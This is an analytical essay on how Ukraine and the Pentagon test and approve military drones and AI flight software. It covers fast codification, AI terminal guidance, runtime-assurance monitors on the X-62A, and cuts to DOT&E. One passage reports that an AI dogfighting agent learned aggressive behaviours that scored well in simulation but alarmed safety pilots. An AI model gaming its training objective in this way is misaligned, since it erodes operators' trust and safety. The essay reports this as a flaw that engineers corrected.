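The manufacturer does much of the testing. According to guidance from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, it writes the design documents, specifications and operating manual, draws up a test programme, runs the tests and reports the results. The report must include a record confirming each characteristic the manufacturer has declared, as the ministry explains in *Codification of military equipment samples*. These tests can show that a drone performs as the manufacturer claims, but may not show that it suits the unit that will fly it.

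Under the procedure Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described in 2025, a military unit that liked the drone then sent an official request. A ministry commission ran more tests and decided whether to approve the model. Manufacturers could also go through Brave1, a state programme founded in 2023 to connect inventors with the armed forces. Brave1 pays for test samples and helps manufacturers test and improve them.

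A reform of 2 March 2026 removed several of the remaining checks. Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, a law firm's summary, explains that the state no longer has to confirm an urgent need before approving a product, and that manufacturers approve their own technical specifications. The state can also buy small battlefield drones and jammers without its standard quality checks, because the manufacturer issues a quality certificate and takes full responsibility for the product's performance and safety. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Government eases procurement rules for domestic drones, EW systems* reports that each drone gets its own certificate, which the army accepts without sending a representative.

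The rules for ammunition are stricter. A manufacturer may skip the demonstration trials only if state representatives took part in the preliminary trials and approved the test programme. This makes sense because a faulty shell can kill the people handling it, while a faulty drone usually just crashes. The state still tests drones, too. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*, describes range tests with eight manufacturers.

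Some of the rules Ukraine dropped had protected nobody. Pilots of small drones needed an aviation medical examination, and operators had to put their contact details on their drones, which was dangerous in wartime. Now a unit's commander decides who may fly, according to Babel's *The Ministry of Defense has simplified the rules for using drones*. The ministry also exempted single-use drones and those under 15 kilograms from the flight rules for state aircraft, as it reported in *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. These changes are to last until three months after martial law ends.

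Quick approval is of little use if delivery is slow. Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who campaigns for better drones, said in September 2025 that state deliveries took one to six months. A drone battalion commander with the call sign Lyutyy said in LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025) that this is too long because drones quickly go out of date. If a brigade buys 10,000 identical drones, its pilots may fly a hundred of them successfully before the enemy finds a countermeasure.

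The remedy was to let units buy their own equipment. Commanders can now buy tactical drones without complicated approvals, according to Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv to simplify procurement of drones, electronic warfare equipment*. They can also buy parts such as motors and batteries, according to UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front*. Brave1 runs an online market with more than 1,000 products. Units earn points for confirmed hits on Russian targets and can exchange those points for equipment.

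In July 2025 the ministry began a trial of a second marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, in which 12 brigades choose drones and the state pays for them. In two months it delivered 38,683 drones, on average ten days after the order. They cost 600 million hryvnias in total, or about 15,500 hryvnias ($370) each. Faster delivery may matter as much as faster approval, because a drone loses useful life in a warehouse just as it does in testing.

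### What AI guidance added

Most Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video and usually flies into the target. Jamming near the target can cut the pilot's link to the drone and crash it. With AI guidance, the pilot chooses the target and the drone flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres on its own. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025), such guidance was still unworkable on small, cheap drones in early 2024, but reports of Ukrainian units using it appeared that autumn.

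Developers moved quickly partly because they retrained free, open-source models on battlefield data and kept them small enough to run on cheap chips. The military helped by starting to approve guidance modules as separate products, so one module can go into many types of drone. Fitting a module to a new type can still take longer than the paperwork, and for a kit called ZIR it takes several weeks to a month.

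AI guidance reportedly raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, and several people from different organisations agreed that the numbers were correct. Some of these organisations were companies, which may have had an interest in a high figure. This agreement is some evidence, but much weaker than a trial in which similar crews fly drones with and without AI guidance at similar targets.

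The size of the improvement depends on how often pilots succeeded without AI guidance. Bondar's interviewees said that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots usually reach 30 to 50 percent. Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces* gives 20 to 40 percent for both armies. Kirichenko (2025) reports a rise from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. A success rate of 75 percent is a fivefold gain over 15 percent but less than double 40 percent. Only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine contracted in 2024 definitely had AI guidance, so units may also have given these drones to their best crews or saved them for easy targets.

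Success is also loosely defined. Crews expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", which means it will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak point where a hit would destroy it.

A rough calculation suggests that less skilled crews save the most money with guidance modules. Suppose a drone costs $400 and a module costs $300, the price Steckler gives for one Ukrainian make. A crew that succeeds 15 percent of the time spends about $2,700 per hit without the module. If the module raises its success rate to 75 percent, it spends about $930. A skilled crew that succeeds 40 percent of the time without the module spends $1,000 per hit, so the module saves it little money, though it still saves drones and helps against jamming. The main benefit may be that average pilots can perform like good ones. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally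 effective, whereas learning to use the autonomous functions takes less than a day.

Breaking Defense seems to have overstated the effect of AI guidance when it suggested that putting it on half of Ukraine's drones could increase their killing power twelvefold. If half of the drones became three or four times as likely to hit, total hits would be 2 to 2.5 times as high. Ukraine was also making more drones, about 2.2 million in 2024 and an expected 4.5 million or more in 2025, according to OSW (2025), a Polish think tank. Doubling the number of drones as well would make total hits four to five times as high.

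Even the smaller estimates support fielding drones quickly. A module that nearly doubles a skilled crew's hit rate is worth having a year earlier, especially while the enemy is improving its jammers. But nobody can say how much of that year Ukraine gained through quick approval, since the software was also cheap and quick to develop.

### Faults that reached the front

Sternenko estimated that up to 60 percent of the FPV drones the state bought were unusable or needed major rework, as NV reported in *Most government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says* (2025). He blamed slow deliveries and the General Staff, which he said chose drones without caring whether they had the right capabilities. Sternenko was campaigning to change how the state buys drones, and he later became an adviser to the defence minister.

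One brigade's experience suggests that his estimate is plausible but isn't a defect rate. The Third Separate Assault Brigade checks every drone it receives and modifies half of them. Sometimes it changes the transmitters to suit the frequencies that work on its part of the front, which no factory could have known months earlier. Other changes correct real shortcomings. For example, some drones need a second battery in strong wind, but the manufacturer didn't provide for one.

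According to Lyutyy, a drone costs 20,000 to 25,000 hryvnias and a replacement part 4,000, so his unit prefers to pay for the repair. If half of all drones needed a part at that price, rework would add 8 to 10 percent to the average cost of a drone, a modest price for skipping months of qualification. The delay from repairs is a bigger problem, because units have to find the money themselves and then wait for parts from China.

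Fibre-optic drones have had more serious faults. These drones trail a thin glass fibre back to the pilot, so the enemy can't jam the link. Most Ukrainian makers wind the fibre onto spools with homemade machines, and a kink or uneven winding ruins it. A brief power cut can spoil a whole batch. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes a commander whose vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Nobody was hurt, but the crew had to risk another journey to exchange them, so faulty drones can endanger soldiers as well as waste money.

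Manufacturers at first supplied spools, drones and ground stations separately. "We glued, soldered and improvised," one officer said, and many of the drones still crashed for no obvious reason. Manufacturers now deliver complete systems, but each one designs its own ground station, which often doesn't work with other makers' drones, so units end up carrying several control systems. Software had a similar problem early in the war, when a soldier might have ten different programs on one tablet or phone.

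Sampling catches only some of these faults. Ukraine's top drone commander criticised the quality of warheads, as Defence Blog reported in *Ukraine's top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*. Fire Point, which makes drones but buys its warheads from other companies, replied that every twentieth munition is cut open to check the batch. That will reveal a fault in the whole batch. But if five warheads in a batch of 100 are bad, opening five at random has only a 23 percent chance of finding any of them.

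Other problems arise only when many systems operate together. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's drone forces, told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. Steckler also reports friendly fire along a front where hundreds of systems operate at once. Even a thorough test of a single drone on an empty range would not have revealed these problems. Units need to agree on who uses which frequencies and when, which is harder if each unit buys different equipment.

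AI features have failed in the field too. The German company Helsing supplies Ukraine with the HX-2, an attack drone that can find targets on its own for the pilot to confirm. In January 2026, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the HX-2 had trouble taking off, suffered from jamming and lacked some of the AI components meant to let it fly itself. Ukraine paused further orders. Helsing denied a high failure rate at take-off and called the documented results of the first flights encouraging.

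A reporter later watched a Ukrainian crew use an HX-2 near Pokrovsk. The motor would not start at first because the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. It took off on a later attempt, but clouds interfered with its navigation and the crew abandoned the mission. On the next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. According to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), the pilot said the AI still could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed. This account makes the reported launch problems more believable, but one crew's experience can't settle the dispute over the failure rate.

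### Battlefield feedback in place of formal tests

Ukraine has moved much of its drone testing from the range to the front, which has an advantage because few ranges can reproduce Russian jamming. Manufacturers had assured Taras Chmut, who runs a foundation that equips the armed forces, that they had tested their drones against electronic warfare. But "what flies in Kyiv doesn't fly in Pokrovsk," he said. Kyrylo Veres, who commands a drone regiment, invites sceptical manufacturers to fly their products at the front themselves.

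The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern, and the drone struggled in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years and used what they learned to build a successor that can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. CSIS reports that about 1,000 Skydio drones have gone to Ukraine. The X2's failure, and perhaps the Switchblade's, is evidence against relying on formal requirements written for fighting a weaker enemy.

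Feedback works best when the manufacturer has a reason to act on it. Under Veres's agreement with manufacturers, they rework outdated products for free, and he stops buying from those that refuse. DOT-Chain lets brigades contact manufacturers directly and leave reviews. The crew near Pokrovsk has a support chat with Helsing. A sergeant in the crew said that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also performed badly at first, but that the company improved it after complaints and that it has since hit more than half its targets in the area.

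Feedback from troops often fails to reach manufacturers. TechRadar's *The second life of drones* describes manufacturers who sign large contracts and then never hear from the troops. The article also reports that buyers without combat experience often choose the cheapest bid over the best weapon. Direct purchasing doesn't fix this if the person ordering the drone never flies it.

Units can repair some faults quickly. Their workshops replace video transmitters, try out other controllers and adapt drones to Russian jamming every week, according to the Snake Island Institute. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how the developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, sent out software updates within days while units were fighting. A long test beforehand would save little time on faults that can be fixed this quickly.

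Short tests could still save a lot of trouble, and Ukraine could add them without going back to two-year approvals. Yevheniya Zakrevska, a soldier who flies drones, complained that manufacturers still offered models that could not operate without GPS, although GPS has been unusable near the front for years. Checking whether a drone can start, fly and land without it should take a day at most. A similar check of a fibre-optic spool at the factory would be less of a burden than a drive under fire.

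Some foreign firms have combined a range test with a trial at the front. In 2024 Shield AI, another American company, flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven jammers at once at a Ukrainian range. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike. They ordered more than 200 drones, but the company could build only 120 a year, so quicker approval would not have sped up use at scale.

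### Russia kept pace

Faster approval has not kept Ukraine ahead in every type of drone. Russia took Ukraine by surprise in 2024 when it adopted fibre-optic drones at scale. Steckler reports that senior Ukrainian leaders had at first resisted these drones because they seemed low-tech. Russia also buys ready-wound spools of fibre from China, while Ukrainian firms had to learn to wind their own. In January 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that his forces were still catching up. The delay came from a poor decision and a lack of machinery, which a ten-day approval could not have corrected.

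Ukraine and Russia look closer in AI. Both have worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Russia as moving step by step towards autonomous decisions, much as Ukraine is.

Russia has quality problems too. Tom's Hardware's *Russian-made Shahed drones are disintegrating in the air before reaching their targets* relays reports that Russian factories use inferior parts and press their workers to meet production quotas. The share of these long-range drones that hit their targets has reportedly fallen since October 2025. Poor workmanship may be part of the reason, but better Ukrainian air defences would also lower the hit rate.

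### Where the method works

Ukraine can test drones at the front because a failed drone costs a few hundred dollars and its pilot sits some distance away. A soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about weapons that fail: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." The unit can do this because many other manufacturers offer replacements. An army with a single supplier would have to keep using the faulty drone or go without one.

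Constant use is just as important. If a fault appears in one flight out of 100, an army that flies thousands of drones a day will see it within hours. In peacetime, a unit that flies ten times a month might need most of a year to see it once. The United States could copy Ukraine's approval times, but without a war it would get far fewer reports of faults.

The war also changes which risks people will accept. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, so a drone that works half the time may save soldiers who would otherwise have none. A country at peace gains much less from getting the same drone six months early, and would find a crash near a town harder to justify.

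Soldiers can report only the faults they notice. Early in the war, Ukrainian troops coordinated operations over WhatsApp and Telegram, which were convenient and seemed to work well. But the apps leaked data about who was communicating, and a captured phone could reveal more. In September 2024 the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russia could use it to track movements and calibrate missile strikes. Users were unlikely to notice the leaks because their messages still arrived. A security review might have found the problem before so many units depended on the apps.

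A drone's mistaken attack on civilians may go unreported for the same reason, particularly if the drone was out of contact. Goussac and Boulanin write that products funded or sold through Brave1 reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public. Ukraine's digital ministry has said that it does not plan to regulate AI in defence, so that regulation doesn't slow innovation. The main safeguard is therefore the pilot, who still chooses or confirms the target.

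Ukraine has been more careful with expensive systems. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently, and there were crashes linked to pilot error in that time. Although Ukraine approves drones in weeks, it took well over a year to use a proven aircraft effectively because it could not accept losing jets and pilots as a way to learn.

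Ukraine has not fielded fully autonomous drones at scale. People still outperform the available autonomous systems, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. These pilots also do much of the testing, because they see the video freeze or the drone drift off course and complain to the manufacturer. If a drone flew out of contact and chose its own target, nobody could report what went wrong, so its developers would need to find more of its faults before delivering it.

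## Test methods that shorten the wait

Ukraine shortened the wait for new drones mainly by testing less before delivery. Armed forces can also test faster, which usually means spending money on safety work well before a system is ready to test. In the earlier arithmetic, faster testing lowers q (the delay a test causes) but not c (the chance that the test catches a fault).

### A monitor that takes over

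Runtime assurance lets engineers fly software that they cannot fully check in advance. They put a simple, trusted monitor between a complex or learned controller and the aircraft. The monitor passes on the controller's commands while they are safe and takes over when the controller is about to break a limit. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system works the same way, with a human pilot in place of the controller. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove how a neural network will behave.

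The difficult part is the takeover rule. A jet that is still above its minimum altitude may already be diving too steeply to recover, so checking the altitude alone is not enough. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that keeps calculating whether the aircraft could still escape. Engineers supply a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves, a measure of its distance from each limit, and a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The monitor predicts what would happen if the turn began now. The smallest distance from any limit along that predicted path is the safety margin, m, provided that the aircraft could also complete the turn. The monitor then blends two commands:

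command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β × m)

Here β is a positive number that engineers choose. The backup manoeuvre has a weight of 5 percent when β × m is 3, about 50 percent when it is 0.7, and 100 percent when the margin reaches zero. Because control shifts gradually, the pilot feels no sudden jerk and can fly close to a limit without losing all control.

In September 2024 the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested the monitor on the X-62A, a modified F-16. A pilot tried to exceed limits on acceleration, altitude and position. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, though the acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. If the tests were random trials, 14 successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19 percent. The mathematical proof behind the monitor is stronger evidence,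 but it applies to a simplified model that ignores wind. The monitor also supervised a human pilot in these tests, not an AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related monitor to a neural network, but only in simulation.

A monitor could greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a dangerous failure must happen no more than once in a million flight hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence by flying the AI alone, testers would need about three million hours without a failure. Now suppose the AI would break a limit at most once in 1,000 hours without the monitor, and the monitor fails to prevent at most one in 1,000 of these violations. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a dangerous failure happens at most once in a million hours. Testers can check the AI's rate in about 3,000 hours and the monitor's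 by provoking it to intervene about 3,000 times, with many of those tests in a simulator. If developers later change the AI, they can keep the monitor and most of the evidence for it.

The calculation fails if one fault affects both parts. A broken altimeter, for example, could cause the AI to dive and the monitor to allow it.

### The F-16 that AI flew

The X-62A had a simpler safety system when AI first flew it. If the aircraft reached a preset limit, the system disconnected the experimental software, and a safety pilot on board took over. The pilot could also switch off the AI at any time and land the aircraft.

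The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran one of the two programmes that used the jet. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that its software went from simulated dogfights to a real F-16 in less than three years. AI agents flew 12 test flights in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers could swap one programme's software for the other's in minutes. An official from the second programme credited the safety system with letting the team fly an agent, update it and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. By comparison, the wait for each update to the Marine Corps helicopters was six to eight weeks.

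The school's research director told Breaking Defense (2023) that the X-62A could fly twice a day and that engineers could change its software on the spot, because the parked aircraft served as its own simulator. The AI was dogfighting a human pilot less than a year after the team first installed it. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Even so, a team member told The Air Current that every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

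DARPA's programme manager estimated that the upgraded aircraft had brought forward full-scale flight tests of AI by at least a year. This is one of the few estimates of the time such a tool saves, but the manager had an interest in the programme's success. The estimate also covers the whole upgrade, including easier software installation, so how much of the year the safety system saved is unknown.

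The safety pilots also exposed a problem with the AI's training. The AI had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation, but in the real jet, test pilots switched it off in response to many of the novel behaviours that had excited its developers, as Josh Wallin of CNAS explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. An AI trained in a simulator learns whatever scores well there, and a near-collision may not lower its score. Shield AI (2025), which took part in the tests, reports that its AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, for example, so pilots suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately.

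Switching the AI off protected the aircraft but ended the test each time, so an AI that keeps alarming its pilot produces little data. Wallin proposes involving operators during development. If pilots had watched the simulated fights, they might have objected to the same behaviour months before the first flight.

So far the X-62A has sped up research more than fielding. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that testing on it takes too much money and time to support plans for more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft, and that the tests lacked real sensors and contested conditions. Engineers have since fitted an infrared sensor, and the AI used it to make 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. They integrated outside software and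 safety limits for those flights within three months. But an uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot, so its monitor would need a backup manoeuvre good enough to replace the pilot.

### Testing each version

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, argues that a single test before deployment will not work for AI. He said at the CNAS event where Wallin spoke that updates may come within hours or days in wartime, and that AI that isn't updated becomes outdated and can become "worse than not having AI in the first place".

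Developers can instead test continuously, running a set of automated tests on every new version. Versions that pass go on to a simulator, then to a simulator connected to real hardware, and then to a short trial on a range. When a fielded system fails in a new way, developers add that failure to the tests. Rerunning the old tests suits learned software because it may reveal a fault caused by a repair. Testers can then focus the final test on what has changed.

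Developers can save more time by separating safety-critical code, such as flight control, from the rest. Suppose a full test takes 26 weeks and a limited one takes two. If nine out of ten updates don't change the critical code, the average test takes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 26 = 4.4 weeks. This works only if the other code can't interfere with the critical code. If a change to the route planner can overload the computer that runs flight control, a two-week test may miss the danger.

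The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends both methods and says that separating code saves time and money, but gives no measurements. It also lists obstacles to continuous testing: contracts may not pay for it, large systems make it harder, and Pentagon policy does not always support it.

Opponents of combining tests worry about who would judge the results. The Defense Science Board proposed in 2024 merging parts of developmental and operational testing, and the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* objects that this would compromise the tests' integrity. The National Academies, by contrast, advised the Air Force in 2023 to test AI throughout its life instead of in two separate phases. The objection is reasonable, because the operational test of the F/A-18 radio terminal found failures that the developers'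 own tests had missed. But independent testers could use the developers' data and still run their own trial. They could also keep some tests secret so that developers can't tune a system to pass them.

Frequent updates also need frequent security approval. A standing approval, which the Pentagon calls a continuous authority to operate, covers the process that produces each version instead of the version. Officials examine how developers write, scan and release code, and how they watch for attacks afterwards. Developers may then release any version that passes the agreed checks, without waiting for another signature. A unit could then get each new model as soon as it passed, instead of staying months behind the developer.

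The first version may not arrive any sooner, because officials have to examine the process before anyone can use it. A break-in can also do more damage. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the build process of the American company SolarWinds and hidden malicious code in its official updates. Neither kind of security approval shows that a model can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

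### Shared tools

A good simulator or test range can take years to build, so it seldom speeds up the first programme that pays for it. The Test Pilot School had flown the X-62A for more than two decades before the 2022 upgrade gave it the computing power for machine learning, The Air Current reports. The Pentagon's test specialists held their first workshop on autonomous systems in 2015, according to *Autonomous Systems* by the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, and published the guidebook ten years later. A manager who needs a drone in six months has no reason to fund a two-year simulator, even if ten later programmes would each save months by using it, so the money has to come from someone above the individual programmes.

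Britain launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena in November 2025. Goussac and Boulanin describe it as a platform that compares AI models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A supplier can then take a standard test instead of negotiating a new one with each buyer.

Few standard tests exist for military tasks. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* counts 8,208 benchmarking studies linked to language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and finds that only about 2 percent of such studies concern defence. Most of the defence studies deal with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, so they are little help in testing whether a drone can recognise vehicles.

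Programmes that share a simulator also share its mistakes. If it makes camouflaged vehicles too easy to see, every programme that relies on it will overrate its software. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* warns that testing weapons AI only in simulation could lead to "catastrophic oversights" and calls for physical test ranges. Engineers need real trials to check the simulator as well as the weapon. Ranges are scarce, though, and DOT&E says shortages of test resources limit the Pentagon's capacity to field effective weapons.

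### A contest in place of a long evaluation

Buyers of cheap drones can test finished products against each other and order the best. The Pentagon did this in its Drone Dominance programme, which invited more than two dozen companies to a trial at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. Operators got a two-hour training session, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. NextGen Defense reports that the trial measured strikes at up to 10 kilometres and against urban targets, and that the scores also included production readiness and operators' opinions. The Pentagon had published the scores by 6 March. DroneXL (2026) reports that 11 companies were to receive orders for 30,000 drones in total, worth up to $150 million, or at most $5,000 per drone on average.

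The British company Skycutter won with 99.3 points out of 100, about 12 more than the runner-up, according to DefenseScoop (2026). It developed its fibre-optic drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, with the Ukrainian company SkyFall. Skycutter told Axios (*U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026) that SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month and that the two companies had redesigned the Shrike without Chinese parts, as the programme required.

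A trial of a few weeks could work partly because SkyFall's wartime experience had probably left few serious faults in the design. The short training session was also a useful test. A similar session might have shown years earlier that soldiers could not operate the Spider landmine system.

Contests are less useful for separating similar products. Six of the 11 winners scored between 70 and 73, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, so luck may have helped decide who got an order. A drone that hits 70 percent of the time will often score between 60 and 80 percent over 20 flights. A short trial will also miss most faults that appear once in 1,000 flights. The programme limits the cost of a bad choice by buying in four phases, with larger orders and lower target prices each time. The result is weak evidence about AI that chooses targets, because a person steers the winning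 drone.

### Requirements that suppliers can read in advance

Suppliers could save time before testing begins if they knew what the tests would require. Wallin's report *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) makes eight recommendations, including testable measures of the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, common simulation tools and early talks between programme offices, testers and operators. Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation rules and test procedures. An engineer can design for a maximum rate of mistaken identifications under stated conditions, but can do little with an instruction to make software "reliable".

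The case for these proposals rests on reasoning and includes no measurements of time saved. CNAS's announcement of its recommendations gives no figures and does not mention retrofitting. Goussac and Boulanin say only that clear expectations "could" spare suppliers the expense of retrofitting, and they did not compare programmes that published requirements early with programmes that did not.

NASA's figures on the cost of late corrections make the argument plausible for hardware, but the study of 171 software projects gives it less support. Published requirements can also be wrong, as Skydio found when it built its X2 drone to American requirements that did not account enough for jamming. States would have to revise their requirements as their enemies adapt.

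In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published responsible-AI guidelines. They consist of worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system, with questions on topics such as possible harms and how to handle errors. One stated aim was to speed up programmes by settling goals and risks at the start. Vergun, in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, quotes a supplier who said the guidelines "show promise for actually accelerating technology adoption" because they reveal early the problems that could stop a project.

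Eleven companies tried the guidelines in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* estimates two to six hours per worksheet, so a project with one worksheet at each of the three stages would need 6 to 18 hours. If the worksheets prevented a six-month delay in just one project out of 50, they would save an average of about two and a half working days per project, enough to make up for the 18 hours. But riskier projects take longer, and the unit calls the demand on staff "considerable" even though it had tried to keep the process light. Some companies also lost time asking their lawyers whether the guidelines were legally binding.

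The review does not measure whether any project finished sooner. It reports a correlation between companies' grasp of responsible AI and their overall performance, but gives no figures, and well-run companies may be better at both. We therefore know roughly what it takes to apply the guidelines, but not how much they help. The unit could learn more by recording which problems the worksheets uncovered and how long each took to fix.

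### Targets that a monitor cannot judge

The monitor on the X-62A could enforce limits on acceleration, altitude and position because the aircraft measures all three. No instrument measures whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees, or whether a man with his hands up is surrendering. A monitor that judged such things would need image recognition, which would be about as hard to verify as the software it was checking. It might catch some of that software's mistakes, but if both were trained on similar images, they could make the same ones.

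Engineers can still have a monitor enforce simpler rules, such as keeping a weapon away from the area around a hospital or breaking off an attack when the permitted time runs out. These rules would help the weapon meet the time and area limits in Directive 3000.09. They make an unlawful attack less likely, but they cannot prevent one inside the permitted area. The guidebook's claim that runtime assurance "ensures the ethical deployment of autonomous systems" is therefore too strong.

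Some weapons also have no safe backup action like the level turn that a jet can nearly always make. If a Patriot battery's computer reports an incoming missile, holding fire saves the crew if the target is actually a misidentified aircraft, but troops below may die if the missile is real.

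## What followed when the Pentagon cut testing and approvals

Better simulators and continuous testing cost money before they save any time. In 2025 and 2026 the Pentagon mostly tried a cheaper way to speed up fielding. It cut the staff of its operational test office (DOT&E), told officials to remove obstacles to approving AI, and took the office's annual reports off its website. If safety work mainly causes delay, systems should now reach units sooner without many more failures. If safety work saves time overall, systems delivered early should need more repairs, and more of them should be withdrawn or left unused by units. The cuts are well documented, but there is very little evidence yet of either result.

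### How much the test office lost

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff cut on 27 May 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The office could keep 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The other civilians were to receive dismissal notices or return to the armed services that employed them. Hegseth also put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and ended all contractor support, though the office could ask for some contractors back after 60 days.

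Estimates of the staff losses range from about half to 80 percent, mainly because they cover different groups. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, counted everyone on the government staff. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives the number of civilians on that staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) uses GAO's figures for civilian posts, some of them vacant.

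| Who is counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff (Albon) | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Civilian staff (Military Times) | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Filled civilian posts (Breaking Defense) | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| All civilian posts (Breaking Defense) | 126 | 30 | 76% |

The 74 percent figure comes from a letter to Hegseth that Sen. Warren's office (2026) published in August. It falls between the cut in filled posts and the cut in all posts, so it probably describes only the civilian staff. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of DOT&E, spoke of 80 percent of manpower and "maybe 250 testers" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The office never had that many government employees, so he must have included contractors.

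Some of the posts have since come back. The division figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 30 civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The division for space and strategic weapons fell from 14 posts to three and then rose to nine, while the division for land warfare fell from 19 to four and had regained only one.

DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes, 173 in fiscal year 2025 compared with 265 the year before. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because the reasons for removal included cancelled programmes, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary, according to Breaking Defense. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, lists operational testing of the Army's new rifle among the items removed. The M16's failures in Vietnam showed why lighter oversight of a rifle is a bad idea.

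### The Pentagon's case for the cuts

Hegseth said he wanted to ensure "that warfighters get what they need faster", DefenseScoop reported. He wrote in his memo that an internal review had found the office doing redundant work and work that no law required, which made it harder to field the best systems quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Salaries can explain only a small part of that saving, so most of it must come from contractors and other spending. If each of the 96 lost civilian posts cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $24 million. The Pentagon spent over $7 billion on the failed OCX satellite control system, which is about 23 years of the expected saving. But OCX got into trouble while the test office was at full size, so the comparison does not prove that the office was worth its budget.

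The argument about redundancy has some merit, because the armed services have their own testers and service officials told GAO in 2015 that DOT&E was slow to approve test plans. GAO also found that the 2025 changes had streamlined some processes. But according to the congressional letter, the services are also reducing their own test capacity. If so, there may be less duplication than the internal review assumed. Members of Congress also complained in the letter that, by May 2026, the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

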